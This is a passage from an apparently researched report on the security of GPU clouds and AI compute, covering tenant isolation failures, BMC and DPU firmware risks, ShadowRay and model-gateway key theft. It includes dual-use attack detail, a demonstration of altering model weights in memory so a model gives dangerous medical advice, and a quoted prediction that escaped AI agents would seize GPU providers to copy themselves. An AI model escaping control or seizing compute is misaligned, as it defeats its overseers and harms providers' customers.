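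The testers did not steal or use the key. Nanos and colleagues do not say whether it gave access to clusters rented to other customers, so the finding does not show that one tenant could have controlled another's machines. The provider said the management key was missing because it had hurried to hand over the machines and had not finished preparing the cluster for production. It might also have tightened the root access later, although it described that access as something it had set up, not an oversight.

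Intruders have since reached a customer's machines through its cloud provider. Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers and kept some of its development machines at an outside cloud provider. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that criminals attacked that provider in October 2026, used it to reach the development machines, ran their own program there and obtained datasets and billing records. Greig's account does not show that they used a root key like the one SemiAnalysis described, but Fireworks' customers lost data because of a break-in at their supplier's cloud provider.

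### Separate control planes on shared machines

The most serious finding came from a provider that used vCluster, software that lets several customers share one Kubernetes cluster while each appears to have its own. Each customer gets a separate control plane, where it can start programs and change settings without affecting the others. This provider had chosen an arrangement called *shared nodes*, in which all the customers' control planes ran on one underlying cluster and different customers' programs could run on the same machines.

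The customers therefore shared the machines, the software that managed the chips, and the underlying control plane. vCluster's reply, *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), explains that separate control planes were not enough because they don't stop a program from breaking out of its container on a machine that two customers share. Each customer should have had its own machines on its own network.

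The testers first noticed they could see other customers' project names and details of the physical machines. They then found that all the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date and that the rules meant to block traffic between customers did not work properly. The program on each machine that receives instructions from the Kubernetes control plane was also reachable from the public internet.

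These faults gave the testers three possible ways to reach other customers' credentials and machines. They built a working demonstration of one in an afternoon. The provider then set up a second account, and the testers used their first account to run a program in it. Only in this finding, of the four, did the testers take control of another tenant's machines, and both tenant accounts were their own. Weak segmentation was the main cause, although the demonstration also depended on neglected updates.

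Real customers were on the same cluster. One of them sold access to open-weight models through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' prompts to many providers. An intruder could have read those prompts and perhaps changed the answers. Some people let coding agents run a model's commands without asking first, and such an agent might have run commands that an intruder added to an answer. The testers did not attempt this.

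The provider needed months and several reminders to fix the problem, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations. vCluster says it helped the provider move to a better design before the article appeared. It blames the provider for ignoring its documentation, which tells operators to use *private nodes*, machines reserved for one customer, when they need strong separation.

That criticism is fair to make of the cluster as the testers found it, but perhaps not of the original decision. vCluster says private nodes only became generally available in August 2025, and a provider running software more than two years old had probably built its cluster before then.

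vCluster says that CoreWeave, one of the biggest GPU cloud providers, once made the same mistake of using shared nodes, and that it needed years and a large team to build a replacement. A small provider in a hurry to rent out its chips would be tempted to share nodes too.

### Containers, virtual machines and the network

SemiAnalysis also tested whether a program could escape from its container through a flaw in Nvidia's container software that had been public since 2025. At several providers it could, and the testers gained root access to the virtual machine running the container. To reach other customers, they would have had to break out of the virtual machine as well. Nanos and colleagues reasonably call this a good example of layered security, but they did not try to break out of the virtual machine.

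Hedgehog's *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* cites the audit as proof that neither containers nor virtual machines can reliably separate customers on GPU servers, so the network must. Hedgehog sells software for dividing networks. The audit supports its view of containers, but misconfigured networks also failed to separate customers at two providers. Hedgehog proposes that software generate the network settings from a short description of which customers belong on which part of the network. This would probably have prevented the partition errors, though a mistake in the description would still reach every switch.

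### How far the results apply to other providers

Nanos and colleagues use "most" in their title but don't publish the counts that would support it. They describe one provider with the monitoring key, one with the root key, one with the shared Kubernetes cluster, two with partition errors and "multiple" with the container flaw. Some of these may be the same provider. Readers can't calculate how common any weakness is, even among the 25.

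The providers had given SemiAnalysis access in order to receive a rating, so they were not a random sample. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), the full set of ratings published in September, covered 77 providers and counted 323 in the market, so the 25 audited were about 8% of the providers that SemiAnalysis knows of. A company that expects an inspection has good reason to fix problems first, so the rest of the market may be worse. On the other hand, at least one provider gave SemiAnalysis an unfinished cluster that it might not have given to a paying customer.

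SemiAnalysis did not name the providers with the worst flaws, so their customers can't tell whether the flaws affected them. It did name Microsoft's Azure, which ran an Nvidia driver below the minimum safe version in some of the tested environments but passed other checks. Azure held a gold rating at the time. According to SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*, the ratings compare providers on ten criteria, only one of which is security, so a high rating doesn't guarantee security.

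SemiAnalysis also has a financial interest in the subject. It sells subscriptions, market data and consulting, and it put part of the security article behind a paywall. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) said in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that no client payment was related to the ratings or comments. That may well be true, but an alarming report can still attract subscribers, and SemiAnalysis has a good deal of power over how a provider responds because it can lower the provider's rating.

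vCluster's reply is the best outside support for the most serious finding, because vCluster dealt directly with the provider and confirmed an embarrassing failure involving its own product. It is not a neutral witness. vCluster (2026) had advertised in June that SemiAnalysis's 142 rating criteria named its software as a security requirement, and the reply recommends its products. Still, it would have had an easier time disputing the finding if the finding had been wrong.

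A customer's account gives these findings some support. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, evaluated several leading GPU cloud providers and trusted only one with customers' work. Wendell wrote that some "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms". This is one executive's opinion of companies he did not name, but he was not selling ratings. *Neoclouds Not Ready for AI Networking* (BizTechReports, 2026) reports that the research firm Omdia studied 50 of these providers and found many unprepared for the networking demands of AI. Omdia did not test security, so its study adds little on whether customers can reach one another.

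Larger and older companies make mistakes with tenant isolation too. In September 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, disclosed that outside researchers had found and reported a flaw in its container service that could expose data left on a disk by an earlier customer's program. GPU cloud providers do little to encourage such research. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one, Together, that paid outsiders for reporting flaws.

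### More new flaws, and slow repairs of old ones

SemiAnalysis counted the software flaws published each quarter in five packages central to its tests, including Kubernetes, Docker and Nvidia's chip driver, and saw no clear change. The increase for the Linux kernel was not statistically significant. SemiAnalysis had expected to find that AI had caused a surge.

It did find a significant rise among members of Project Glasswing, the Anthropic programme that gives selected organisations a powerful model for securing their software. Nanos and colleagues were cautious about this result because members had a reason to advertise their repairs. The team had also run many other tests that showed nothing, so this one might have come out positive by chance.

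Other counts show a much larger effect. Epoch AI, a research group, counted only flaws rated high or critical from 21 major organisations. It found about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April was about 490. Epoch AI thinks AI has made flaws easier to find, but that part of the rise may come from more people looking. Cisco Talos, a security research team, found that the number of published flaws of all kinds grew by 49% in the year to the end of June, while the number that attackers were known to have used grew by only 13%.

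The counts differ partly because they cover different things. Five packages are a small sample, and most of the increase could have come from other software. SemiAnalysis soon changed its emphasis. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), published at the end of November, listed rising flaw counts among its main themes and warned that GPU cloud providers and companies that serve AI models had become targets. The August result is best read as an early finding that later evidence has superseded.

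Only a handful of the audited providers had an automated way to follow security bulletins. The others mostly updated their software once a month or less often. The longer a provider takes to patch a newly published flaw, the more time attackers have to exploit it, and AI tools make it easier to turn a public description of a flaw into a working attack.

The testers had mixed results when they tried this. Commercial models refused much of the work, including simple questions about known flaws, and open-weight models sometimes produced code that didn't work as intended. The testers wrote most of the code by hand or with help from open-weight models. Their most serious demonstration still took only an afternoon, on a cluster whose operator hadn't updated its software for two years.

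### Why large AI labs rent whole machines

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent chips from GPU cloud providers. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading labs rent *bare metal*, meaning whole physical servers without the provider's virtual machines. They also insist on zero-trust rules and generally give the provider's staff read-only access to the labs' systems.

A lab with its own servers and its own Kubernetes control plane is not exposed to the attack that SemiAnalysis demonstrated, because no other customer's programs run on its machines. Limiting the provider to read-only access addresses the danger of the root key, because an intruder who stole a provider engineer's account could watch the lab's servers but not log in and change them. With read-only access, the provider can't make as many repairs itself, so the lab needs its own staff to make them.

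A lab that rents whole machines but not an entire cluster may share a fast network with other customers, and it depends on the provider's partition keys to keep its traffic separate. The provider also controls the building and usually the BMCs. SemiAnalysis found that some providers had left BMC networks open to customers, and at least one had left a route from a customer's server into its DPU.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the audit by predicting that AI agents that escape control will try to take over a GPU cloud provider "to run more copies". The labs' precautions would protect their own servers from some of these attempts, but not the provider's other customers, whose machines would suit such an agent just as well. A start-up renting a few chips would struggle to demand the same terms, especially in 2026, when Nanos, Harshe and Kruse found almost no spare chips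 to rent.

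## Management processors and firmware beneath the operating system

A lab that rents whole servers doesn't share them with other customers, but each server still contains smaller computers that the lab may not control. The baseboard management controller (BMC) can restart or reinstall the server, and the data processing unit (DPU), if there is one, handles its network traffic. Both run their own software from their own memory. They are the part of an AI cluster most like a KA-SAT modem, since they are small devices that accept commands and new software remotely and run in the background.

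A server has many other pieces of firmware. *The Neocloud Hardware Management Stack* (2025), an industry guide, says that one Nvidia DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs, has dozens of firmware components, including those in its GPUs, power supplies and network cards. These components depend on one another's versions and need different update tools, so it is hard to keep a whole cluster up to date.

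### What a BMC can do to its server

An administrator who logs in to a BMC has roughly the same control as someone sitting at the server with a screen and keyboard. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that the administrator can change the start-up settings, install firmware and control how the machine boots, and can do some of this while the server is switched off. Conventional security monitoring often misses activity on the BMC.

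An Nvidia team that attacks products to find their flaws examined a BMC firmware package common in data centres. Without access to the source code, the team found 18 flaws and developed nine working attacks, one of which worked before login. From the BMC, the team got into the server's operating system without any user's password. It also confirmed that someone with control of the BMC could turn off Secure Boot, which makes a server start only signed software.

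These findings are fairly believable because they embarrass Nvidia as well as its supplier. The firmware came from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers, and Nvidia's own servers rely on BMCs. AMI fixed the flaws, and Nvidia published its own security notices without waiting for AMI's so that its customers could act sooner.

Nvidia advises operators to put BMCs on an isolated management network and never to expose them to the internet, partly because the BMC's own login can be weak. Many BMCs still accept IPMI, a management protocol from 1998. Researchers have known since 2013 that its login process leaks information an attacker can use to work out a password, and Nvidia's team found the same weakness in the firmware it tested. According to *The Neocloud Hardware Management Stack*, nobody can fix this without breaking the protocol. A newer standard, Redfish, is more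 secure, but manufacturers keep IPMI so that older tools still work.

The guide also says that factory passwords, the simplest kind of shared credential, remain very common on BMCs. Isolating the BMC network makes up for some of these weaknesses, but some of the providers that SemiAnalysis audited had left that network open to customers.

### Why reinstalling a server does not clean it

Reinstalling a server from the standard image overwrites the operating system on its disk but not the BMC's firmware, which is stored in a separate flash memory chip. If an intruder has altered that firmware, the alteration remains, and the altered BMC may even carry out the reinstallation.

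This matters most when a server passes from one customer to another. In 2019 Eclypsium, a firmware security vendor, demonstrated an attack it named Cloudborne. Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* explains that a customer could alter a rented server's BMC, or add an account to it, and then return the server. If the provider did not rewrite the BMC's firmware, the change would remain for the next customer. The attack scored 9.3 on CVSS, a common 0-to-10 scale for the severity of security flaws.

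AI servers have had flaws that would allow the same kind of tampering. Eclypsium's *securing supply chains for genai models and hardware* describes one in the BMCs of Nvidia's DGX servers, also scored 9.3, that let an attacker run code without logging in. Nvidia confirmed this in its security advisory. Eclypsium added that an attacker could have used the flaw to install a permanent backdoor in the firmware and, through it, control the models and training data on the server.

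Eclypsium argues that firmware is harder to protect on bare-metal servers, which large AI labs prefer. A virtual machine normally limits a customer's access to the hardware. A customer who rents the physical server has no such layer, and neither did the previous customer. Eclypsium has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the argument seems right. Renting a whole machine protects a lab from customers who would otherwise share it, but not from anything an earlier customer left in the firmware. The risk is probably lower for a lab that keeps the same servers for years than for a start-up that rents them by the week, because the lab's machines change hands less often.

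A provider can deal with the problem by rewriting the firmware between customers, but no customer is paying for the server during that time. According to *The Neocloud Hardware Management Stack*, loading new GPU firmware takes about 15 minutes, not counting the time to activate it or to rewrite the firmware on the server's other components.

### A login flaw in many makers' BMCs

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC software that let a remote attacker bypass the login. Its severity score was 10.0, the maximum. *The Neocloud Hardware Management Stack* lists HPE, ASUS, ASRock, Lenovo, Nvidia and Supermicro among the makers with affected products.

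Long passwords and codes sent to an administrator's phone do not stop an attacker who can bypass the login, so the network around an unpatched BMC is its main protection. The same flaw existed in servers from competing manufacturers because they had all bought their BMC software from AMI. A flaw in common firmware resembles a shared credential because an attacker who can use it to get into one machine can use it on many others, if they can reach them.

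In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which includes only flaws that CISA has reliable evidence attackers have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list.

Very little else is public about that exploitation. Neither Eclypsium nor the industry guide names an attacker or a victim, or describes any damage. The victims may have had nothing to do with AI. Eclypsium says that MegaRAC is widely used in data centres but only "likely" used in AI infrastructure. However, Nvidia and Supermicro are among the affected makers, which suggests that some AI servers had the flaw.

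The guide also reports that Censys, an internet-scanning company, had seen more than 4,110 MegaRAC systems exposed to the public internet. Many operators were therefore ignoring standard advice, though some of these systems may already have had the fix. The figure does not show how many belonged to AI clusters, and it excludes BMCs on private networks, which an intruder might reach from another machine inside the network. The guide is not very reliable, because it is dated April 2025 but describes events as late as January 2026. Its figures deserve less trust than Eclypsium's account of a flaw that the company found itself.

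After AMI fixes its software, each manufacturer has to adapt the fix to its own servers, and each operator then has to install it. Many of the providers that SemiAnalysis audited were slow to update even ordinary software, and BMC firmware is easy to overlook.

### When the customer is the trusted administrator

A DPU can keep customers' traffic apart only if the customers can't change its rules. But by default, Nvidia's BlueField DPUs use a setting called *host-trusted*, which trusts the administrator of the server they are installed in. Nanos and colleagues explain that the administrator can reach the DPU's processor from the server and install a new operating system on it.

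This default is convenient and fairly safe for a company that uses its own servers, because the same staff manage the server and the DPU. But a GPU cloud provider that rents out whole servers usually gives the customer the root account. Under this default, root access also gives the customer control of the DPU, which the provider installed to restrict the customer.

Nvidia offers a *zero-trust* setting that prevents this. The DPU then appears to the server as an ordinary network card, and the server's administrator can't reach the DPU's controls or replace its software. Nvidia documents both settings, so a provider that rents out servers with the default setting has made a mistake. But a busy provider may never change the default, especially if it follows Nvidia's standard design without checking who must be trusted for that design to be secure.

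In early tests at only a handful of providers, Nanos and colleagues found at least one server where the customer had a route into the DPU. They do not say they used it, so they demonstrated a dangerous setting rather than a takeover. The sample is also too small to show how common the mistake is.

A DPU, which is a second computer in the server, also keeps its software when an administrator reinstalls the server. When a provider reuses the server, the next customer may therefore receive a DPU that a previous customer has changed. Nanos and colleagues recommend rewriting the DPU's operating system and firmware between customers. Patel and Nishball's advice to leave DPUs out would at least avoid this risk.

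### Signed firmware and attestation

Signature checks prevent simple tampering with firmware, but the program that checks the signature can have flaws. In 2025, researchers disclosed flaws in Supermicro's BMCs that let a specially made firmware file pass the check, The Hacker News reported.

A valid signature also does not make a firmware version safe. An old release with a known flaw still carries its maker's signature, so an attacker might try to reinstall it. Manufacturers can block older versions, but operators sometimes need to go back to one when an update causes trouble. *The Neocloud Hardware Management Stack* describes this as an unresolved tension in the industry's firmware standards.

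Some newer designs add a *root of trust*, a small, separate piece of hardware that checks firmware before the rest of the machine relies on it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust. Google and Microsoft have committed to putting it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. Microsoft's Cerberus project also monitors firmware as the machine reads it and can help restore a good copy. If it works as intended, a server with such hardware could recover from some damage of the kind that left KA-SAT's modems unable to start, but this won't help servers that companies have already bought without it.

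*Attestation* lets an owner check what a distant machine is running without relying only on the machine's own report. When the machine starts, its hardware takes a fingerprint of its firmware and software and signs it. An outside service compares the fingerprint with a list of known good ones. In Nvidia's version, which covers both the GPU and the main processor, the machine receives secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, only after it passes this check. A server with altered software should therefore never get a usable copy of the model.

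Attestation partly addresses Pavur's point about having to trust a compromised device's own reports, because the signature comes from hardware that an intruder in the operating system should not be able to control. But it covers only the components that the hardware measures, and Nvidia says the check typically happens once, at start-up, to avoid slowing the model's answers. Attestation alone would not reveal a change made after that check.

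### Changing a model after the checks

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published a demonstration of this kind of late change. Its researchers altered a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, while the model was in the memory of a running machine. Nvidia was a partner in the work, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) on Eclypsium's website.

The researchers changed the model's answers in two ways, according to a Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026). The altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate medical help. Eclypsium said that the attack could take less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

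The demonstration is good evidence that someone who can write to a model's memory can change its answers without making it obviously malfunction. In an earlier attack, in 2025, other researchers corrupted the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics card and cut a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%, according to Eclypsium. An operator would soon notice that failure, but might not notice a model that gave bad advice only on chest pain.

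何 does not report how much the probability of an invasion rose, or how often the altered model gave the dangerous advice. Two examples also can't show how precisely an attacker could control a model across thousands of subjects. According to Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Eclypsium's report suggests that a similar change could make a coding model more likely to write insecure software. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, not one of the two results 何 describes.

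The attack depends on a large assumption, that the attacker already controls something with deep access to the machine. Eclypsium's report, quoted in IBTimes' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), says that "a sufficiently privileged component" can change a model after the normal checks have finished. Geller reports that the easiest target would be the host machine that runs the model, with its operating system and graphics drivers, so an attacker would not necessarily need to start with the BMC or other firmware.

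The headline of a CNN story by Lyngaas (2026), *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, omits the assumption that the intruder already has deep access. The researchers showed what an intruder could do with that access, which is serious, but they did not show that outsiders can easily gain it.

Nvidia's public response was cooler than Eclypsium's description of the partnership. 何 reports that a spokesperson said the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block this route. Both companies could be right, since researchers can show that an attack works on a machine without certain protections, and those protections can stop it elsewhere. Operators still need to know whether the protections are switched on in the machines they rent, which Nvidia did not address.

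Both companies also have a commercial interest, since Eclypsium sells products that monitor firmware and Nvidia had just announced a security platform meant to guard against hardware attacks. Eclypsium had joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups the previous December (Eclypsium, 2025). According to 何, two independent hardware security specialists endorsed the findings, which is better support than either company's own statements.

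### How close this comes to KA-SAT

A BMC resembles a KA-SAT modem in the ways that mattered most in the 2022 attack. Both accept commands over a management network, run software from flash memory and let the operator change that software remotely. Santamarta found that a KA-SAT modem could check firmware signatures and still run an unsigned program for a management server. The flaws in Supermicro's BMCs differ in detail, but they too can let a device with a signature check run software it should have rejected.

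The three weaknesses also appear at this level, though not all in one documented attack. Factory passwords are shared credentials, and a flaw in AMI's software affected machines from many manufacturers at once. Remote management is powerful by design. The quality of segmentation depends on whether a provider has isolated its BMCs and locked its DPUs.

A wiped server is easier to recover than a wiped modem, largely because an administrator can repair it remotely through the BMC. If the administrator can no longer trust the BMC, someone may have to repair each server by hand, though the owner at least knows where the servers are and has technicians nearby.

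The biggest difference is that the KA-SAT attacker disabled tens of thousands of devices, whereas there appears to be no public case of anyone disabling a fleet of AI servers through firmware. The public evidence for AI servers consists of flaws, laboratory demonstrations, at least one badly configured DPU and a US government listing that confirms exploitation of a BMC flaw without describing the victims. Eclypsium's article on AI servers does not mention a disabled fleet, although the company would have a commercial reason to do so. Nor do Nanos and colleagues, who were collecting examples of bad security at GPU cloud providers.

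This lack of cases is fairly good evidence that no large, visible attack of this kind has happened, because customers would notice if thousands of expensive servers stopped working. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has secretly altered the firmware of AI servers, because the owners often have no routine way to find out.

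## Attacks on exposed job schedulers and model gateways

Attackers can take control of an AI cluster without touching its firmware. Since at least September 2023, they have run their own programs through control-plane software that its owners left reachable from the internet. In the best-documented cases, they were after money, and they mined cryptocurrency on the machines and copied passwords and keys.

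### What schedulers and gateways can do

Ray is an open-source scheduler for AI work. It can spread one *job*, a program to be run, across many machines, so a researcher can train or run a model too large for one machine. Oligo Security, which sells tools that protect software while it runs, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

A Ray job can be any program, so anyone who can submit jobs can do almost anything with the cluster. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, an outsider who reached an unprotected Ray cluster could also delete existing jobs.

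A model gateway passes each prompt to a suitable model and can also hold the model suppliers' API keys. Suppose a company has forty programs that use models from three suppliers. Its engineers could put all three keys in every program, but it is tidier to keep them in one gateway and give each program a *virtual key* that works only there. If one program causes problems, an engineer can cancel its virtual key without affecting the others.

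This arrangement is sensible, but it puts all the valuable keys in one place. Unlike a virtual key, a stolen supplier's key works without the gateway, so a thief can use the model service from anywhere and the company is charged for it.

### ShadowRay

Ray originally had no login, so anyone who could reach a cluster's dashboard, the web page for managing it, could submit a job. In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had been doing this to clusters on the open internet, and named the campaign ShadowRay. The earliest trace Oligo found dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the missing login appeared in public vulnerability databases. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected.

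The number of systems the attackers reached is unclear. Oligo wrote of thousands of compromised servers and, elsewhere in the same report, of hundreds of compromised clusters. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted only 315 exposed hosts on 28 March (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). These figures may be compatible, because one dashboard can control a cluster of many machines, so a few hundred dashboards could control thousands of servers. Some owners had probably also taken their clusters offline by 28 March.

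Most of the clusters Oligo identified were already running cryptocurrency miners or had an open connection that the attackers could use to return. Job records showed that the attackers had copied files of scrambled passwords. Oligo also found many other secrets on the machines, including database passwords, login keys for other servers, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack. Oligo did not establish that the attackers had used all of these, and attackers who only wanted to mine cryptocurrency might not have done so.

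Oligo estimated that the compromised machines and computing power might be worth almost a billion dollars. This is not an estimate of what the victims lost. Oligo said renting one GPU machine could cost as much as $858,480 a year. Even at that price, it would take about 1,165 machines rented for a year to reach a billion dollars.

### The second wave

In November 2025, Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a new campaign by different attackers that may have begun in September 2024. It reported that more than 230,000 Ray servers were by then exposed to the internet. The number of victims was smaller. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. The growth in exposed servers is also uncertain, because the article describes it both as a rise from a few thousand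 and as a tenfold increase, which can't both be right.

The attackers spread through a cluster by using Ray's normal ability to run a program on every machine. They generally tried to use only about 60% of a cluster's capacity, disguised their programs as ordinary system services, and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. They also used captured clusters to search for more targets.

The infected machines fetched updated instructions every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site where programmers store code. GitLab closed the attackers' account on 5 November, and by 10 November they had moved to its rival GitHub. When GitHub closed that account a week later, they opened another within two hours.

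One of the clusters the attackers captured had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also stole database passwords and used some clusters for denial-of-service attacks on other people's websites. From one compromised server, Lumelsky and Elbaz could see a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets.

They also did some damage to their victims' work. Several groups were competing for the same machines, and their scripts shut down rival miners, often along with the owner's programs. One script looked for anything using more than 25% of a processor, which could include a legitimate training run. The damage to owners' work was probably a side effect of the competition.

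### Flaw or deployment error

Bishop Fox, one of the security companies that reported the missing login in 2023, listed it as a vulnerability and advised users to keep Ray on an isolated network. Anyscale, which develops Ray, agreed with the advice, but its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that the missing login is "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug".

Anyscale reasons that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so anyone who can reach the dashboard is supposed to be able to run code, and protection has to come from the network around the cluster. The company also worried that users would rely too much on a built-in login and neglect the network. When Oligo reported evidence of attacks, Anyscale described the affected clusters as "misconfigured" and released a tool to help owners find open ports.

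Oligo replied that Ray's own Kubernetes instructions encouraged users to make the dashboard reachable through all of the machine's network connections. AI specialists install Ray, and many of them know little about security. The dispute also did harm, because many scanning tools skip vulnerabilities marked as disputed, so a company could scan its systems and get no warning. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a public record of the flaw, rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10 and still marked it as disputed in October 2026.

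Ray is not unusual in this respect. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) argue in *InferD* that makers of AI software often assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one, so exposure is predictable. They cite a study of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services that found many had no login or encryption.

Anyscale can fairly say that an operator who puts a scheduler on the open internet, against the manual's advice, has made a mistake. But when so many operators make the same mistake, the default is also at fault, and Anyscale has moved towards that view. In 2023 it already conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login. It announced one on 21 November 2025, three days after the report on the second wave, in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), which called the lack of a login "a missing layer".

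Ray's login was off by default in the first version that included it, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that default as a flaw in itself. According to Ray's documentation, the login is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. Clusters running older versions don't get a login until somebody upgrades them.

Ray's new login uses a single token shared by every machine and user of a cluster. The token never expires, and Ray stores it unencrypted by default. This is still far better than having no login, because a stranger scanning the internet does not have the token, and an operator can give each cluster its own.

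Ray's security guide still tells operators to isolate the network and treats the login as an extra layer, but they need both. In August 2026, CISA added a separate Ray flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*). Versions of Ray before 2.52.0 had weak protection against browser-based attacks, in which a malicious web page sends requests from the browser of whoever opens it. An engineer's browser may already be inside the private network.

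### Keys stolen from a model gateway

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source model gateway, and unlike early versions of Ray, it has a login. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes an attack on one LiteLLM gateway that Microsoft investigated, along with attacks on two other kinds of AI software. It does not report how many organisations the attackers hit or how much money they made, so it is better evidence of the attackers' methods than of the scale of the attacks.

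Microsoft thinks the intruder probably combined two published flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands on the gateway through a feature meant for testing connections. The other could let an outsider get past the login.

Once inside, the intruder read the running gateway's settings, much as the agents at Hugging Face read those of the dataset workers, to look for the keys to model services, the gateway's master key and its database password. The intruder then used the database password to copy records of models and virtual keys. The intruder also prepared the machine for mining and removed rival miners' scheduled tasks. Finally, the intruder added a login key to a service account, which could have let them back in even after the owner fixed the original flaw.

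In another case, the intruder altered RAGFlow, an application that lets models draw on a company's documents, so that it copied each new model key when someone entered it. An owner who noticed the theft and replaced the keys through RAGFlow would have exposed the new ones too. Microsoft saw no cryptocurrency mining in this case.

The remaining case resembles ShadowRay. The attackers probably got past the login of Kestra, a system for running automated tasks, and submitted a task of their own. That task read neighbouring programs' settings, which often include passwords, and installed a cryptocurrency miner.

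Gund and Maniath recommend treating a gateway as one of a company's most sensitive stores of secrets. They advise operators to give each team a virtual key with a spending limit instead of sharing the master key, and to keep the suppliers' keys in a separate, managed store. An attacker who broke into the gateway could still misuse any key the gateway could fetch, but would not find every key in its settings.

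### What attackers sent to decoys

Researchers have used honeypots to find out how often attackers look for such systems. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four honeypots that imitated Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses in 84 days. Most were automated attempts to find servers and list their models, but others were attempts to install miners, run other code or exhaust the machine's resources. In a separate 90-day operation, Wiz recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and other AI services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*.

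Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded a more specialised attack on their imitation LiteLLM gateway. Over eight weeks, it received 601 requests from three IP addresses containing a program to collect credentials. The program would have searched for about 80 named secrets, then used the machine's own cloud identity to request more from the company's key stores. Three days after the first version arrived, the gateway received another that could also search Kubernetes.

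The program would have hidden the stolen keys in the gateway's normal reply, so a company that watched only for suspicious outgoing connections would have missed the theft. The decoy did not run anything, so the attackers got nothing. Three addresses are too few to show how common such attacks are, but the new version suggests that somebody was improving a tool for stealing keys from model gateways.

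### Blinding the monitoring is not taking command

Outsiders can also interfere with the systems that monitor a cluster. Many of these systems get readings from each GPU through Nvidia's DCGM Exporter. In October, Markovic (2026) reported in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* on a flaw that Nvidia had announced in July. An outsider could crash the exporter by sending it so many requests that it ran out of memory.

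The security company Lava, which found the flaw, located more than 2,000 servers that exposed the exporter to the internet without a login. Together, the servers reported over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million, and belonged to nearly 300 organisations. About a quarter of the servers, roughly 500, also exposed the debugging pages that made the crash possible. Some of the others still publicly revealed exactly which chips they had and how busy those chips were.

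When an attacker crashes the exporter, the owner can no longer monitor the GPUs, as Enercon could no longer monitor its wind turbines, but the GPUs may well carry on working. The crash doesn't let the attacker start a program, steal a model or erase a disk, though Lava warned that the flaw might also disrupt AI work. It is probably more dangerous when combined with another attack, because an administrator who can't monitor the GPUs is less likely to notice somebody else's miner on them.

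### Why these attackers stole and the KA-SAT attackers destroyed

The attackers in these cases mostly wanted computing time to mine cryptocurrency and keys they could use or sell, while the KA-SAT attackers wanted to disable modems. But both had much the same kind of access. At KA-SAT, a management command started a wiper on tens of thousands of modems, and in the second ShadowRay wave, a Ray job started the attackers' program on every machine in a cluster. Ray does not check whether a program mines cryptocurrency or erases data, so it would also have started a wiper.

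An intruder could commit sabotage without a wiper by deleting jobs, and Oligo pointed out that the ShadowRay attackers could have corrupted models during training or encrypted databases for ransom. The second group's infected machines checked for new instructions every 15 minutes, so the group could have switched them all from mining to wiping data by changing the file they fetched. The owners could probably still have reinstalled the servers through their BMCs, which a scheduler does not normally control.

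Miners have a good reason not to wipe servers, since a wiped server earns them nothing. As at Hugging Face, the intruders' restraint is little evidence of how good the owners' defences were. That restraint could also end without a new break-in, because a thief can sell access to someone who wants to do damage. Lumelsky and Elbaz raise the possibility of resale for the stolen database passwords, and a buyer who wanted an outage could use a captured scheduler to cause one.

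## Proposals to let AI chips be disabled remotely

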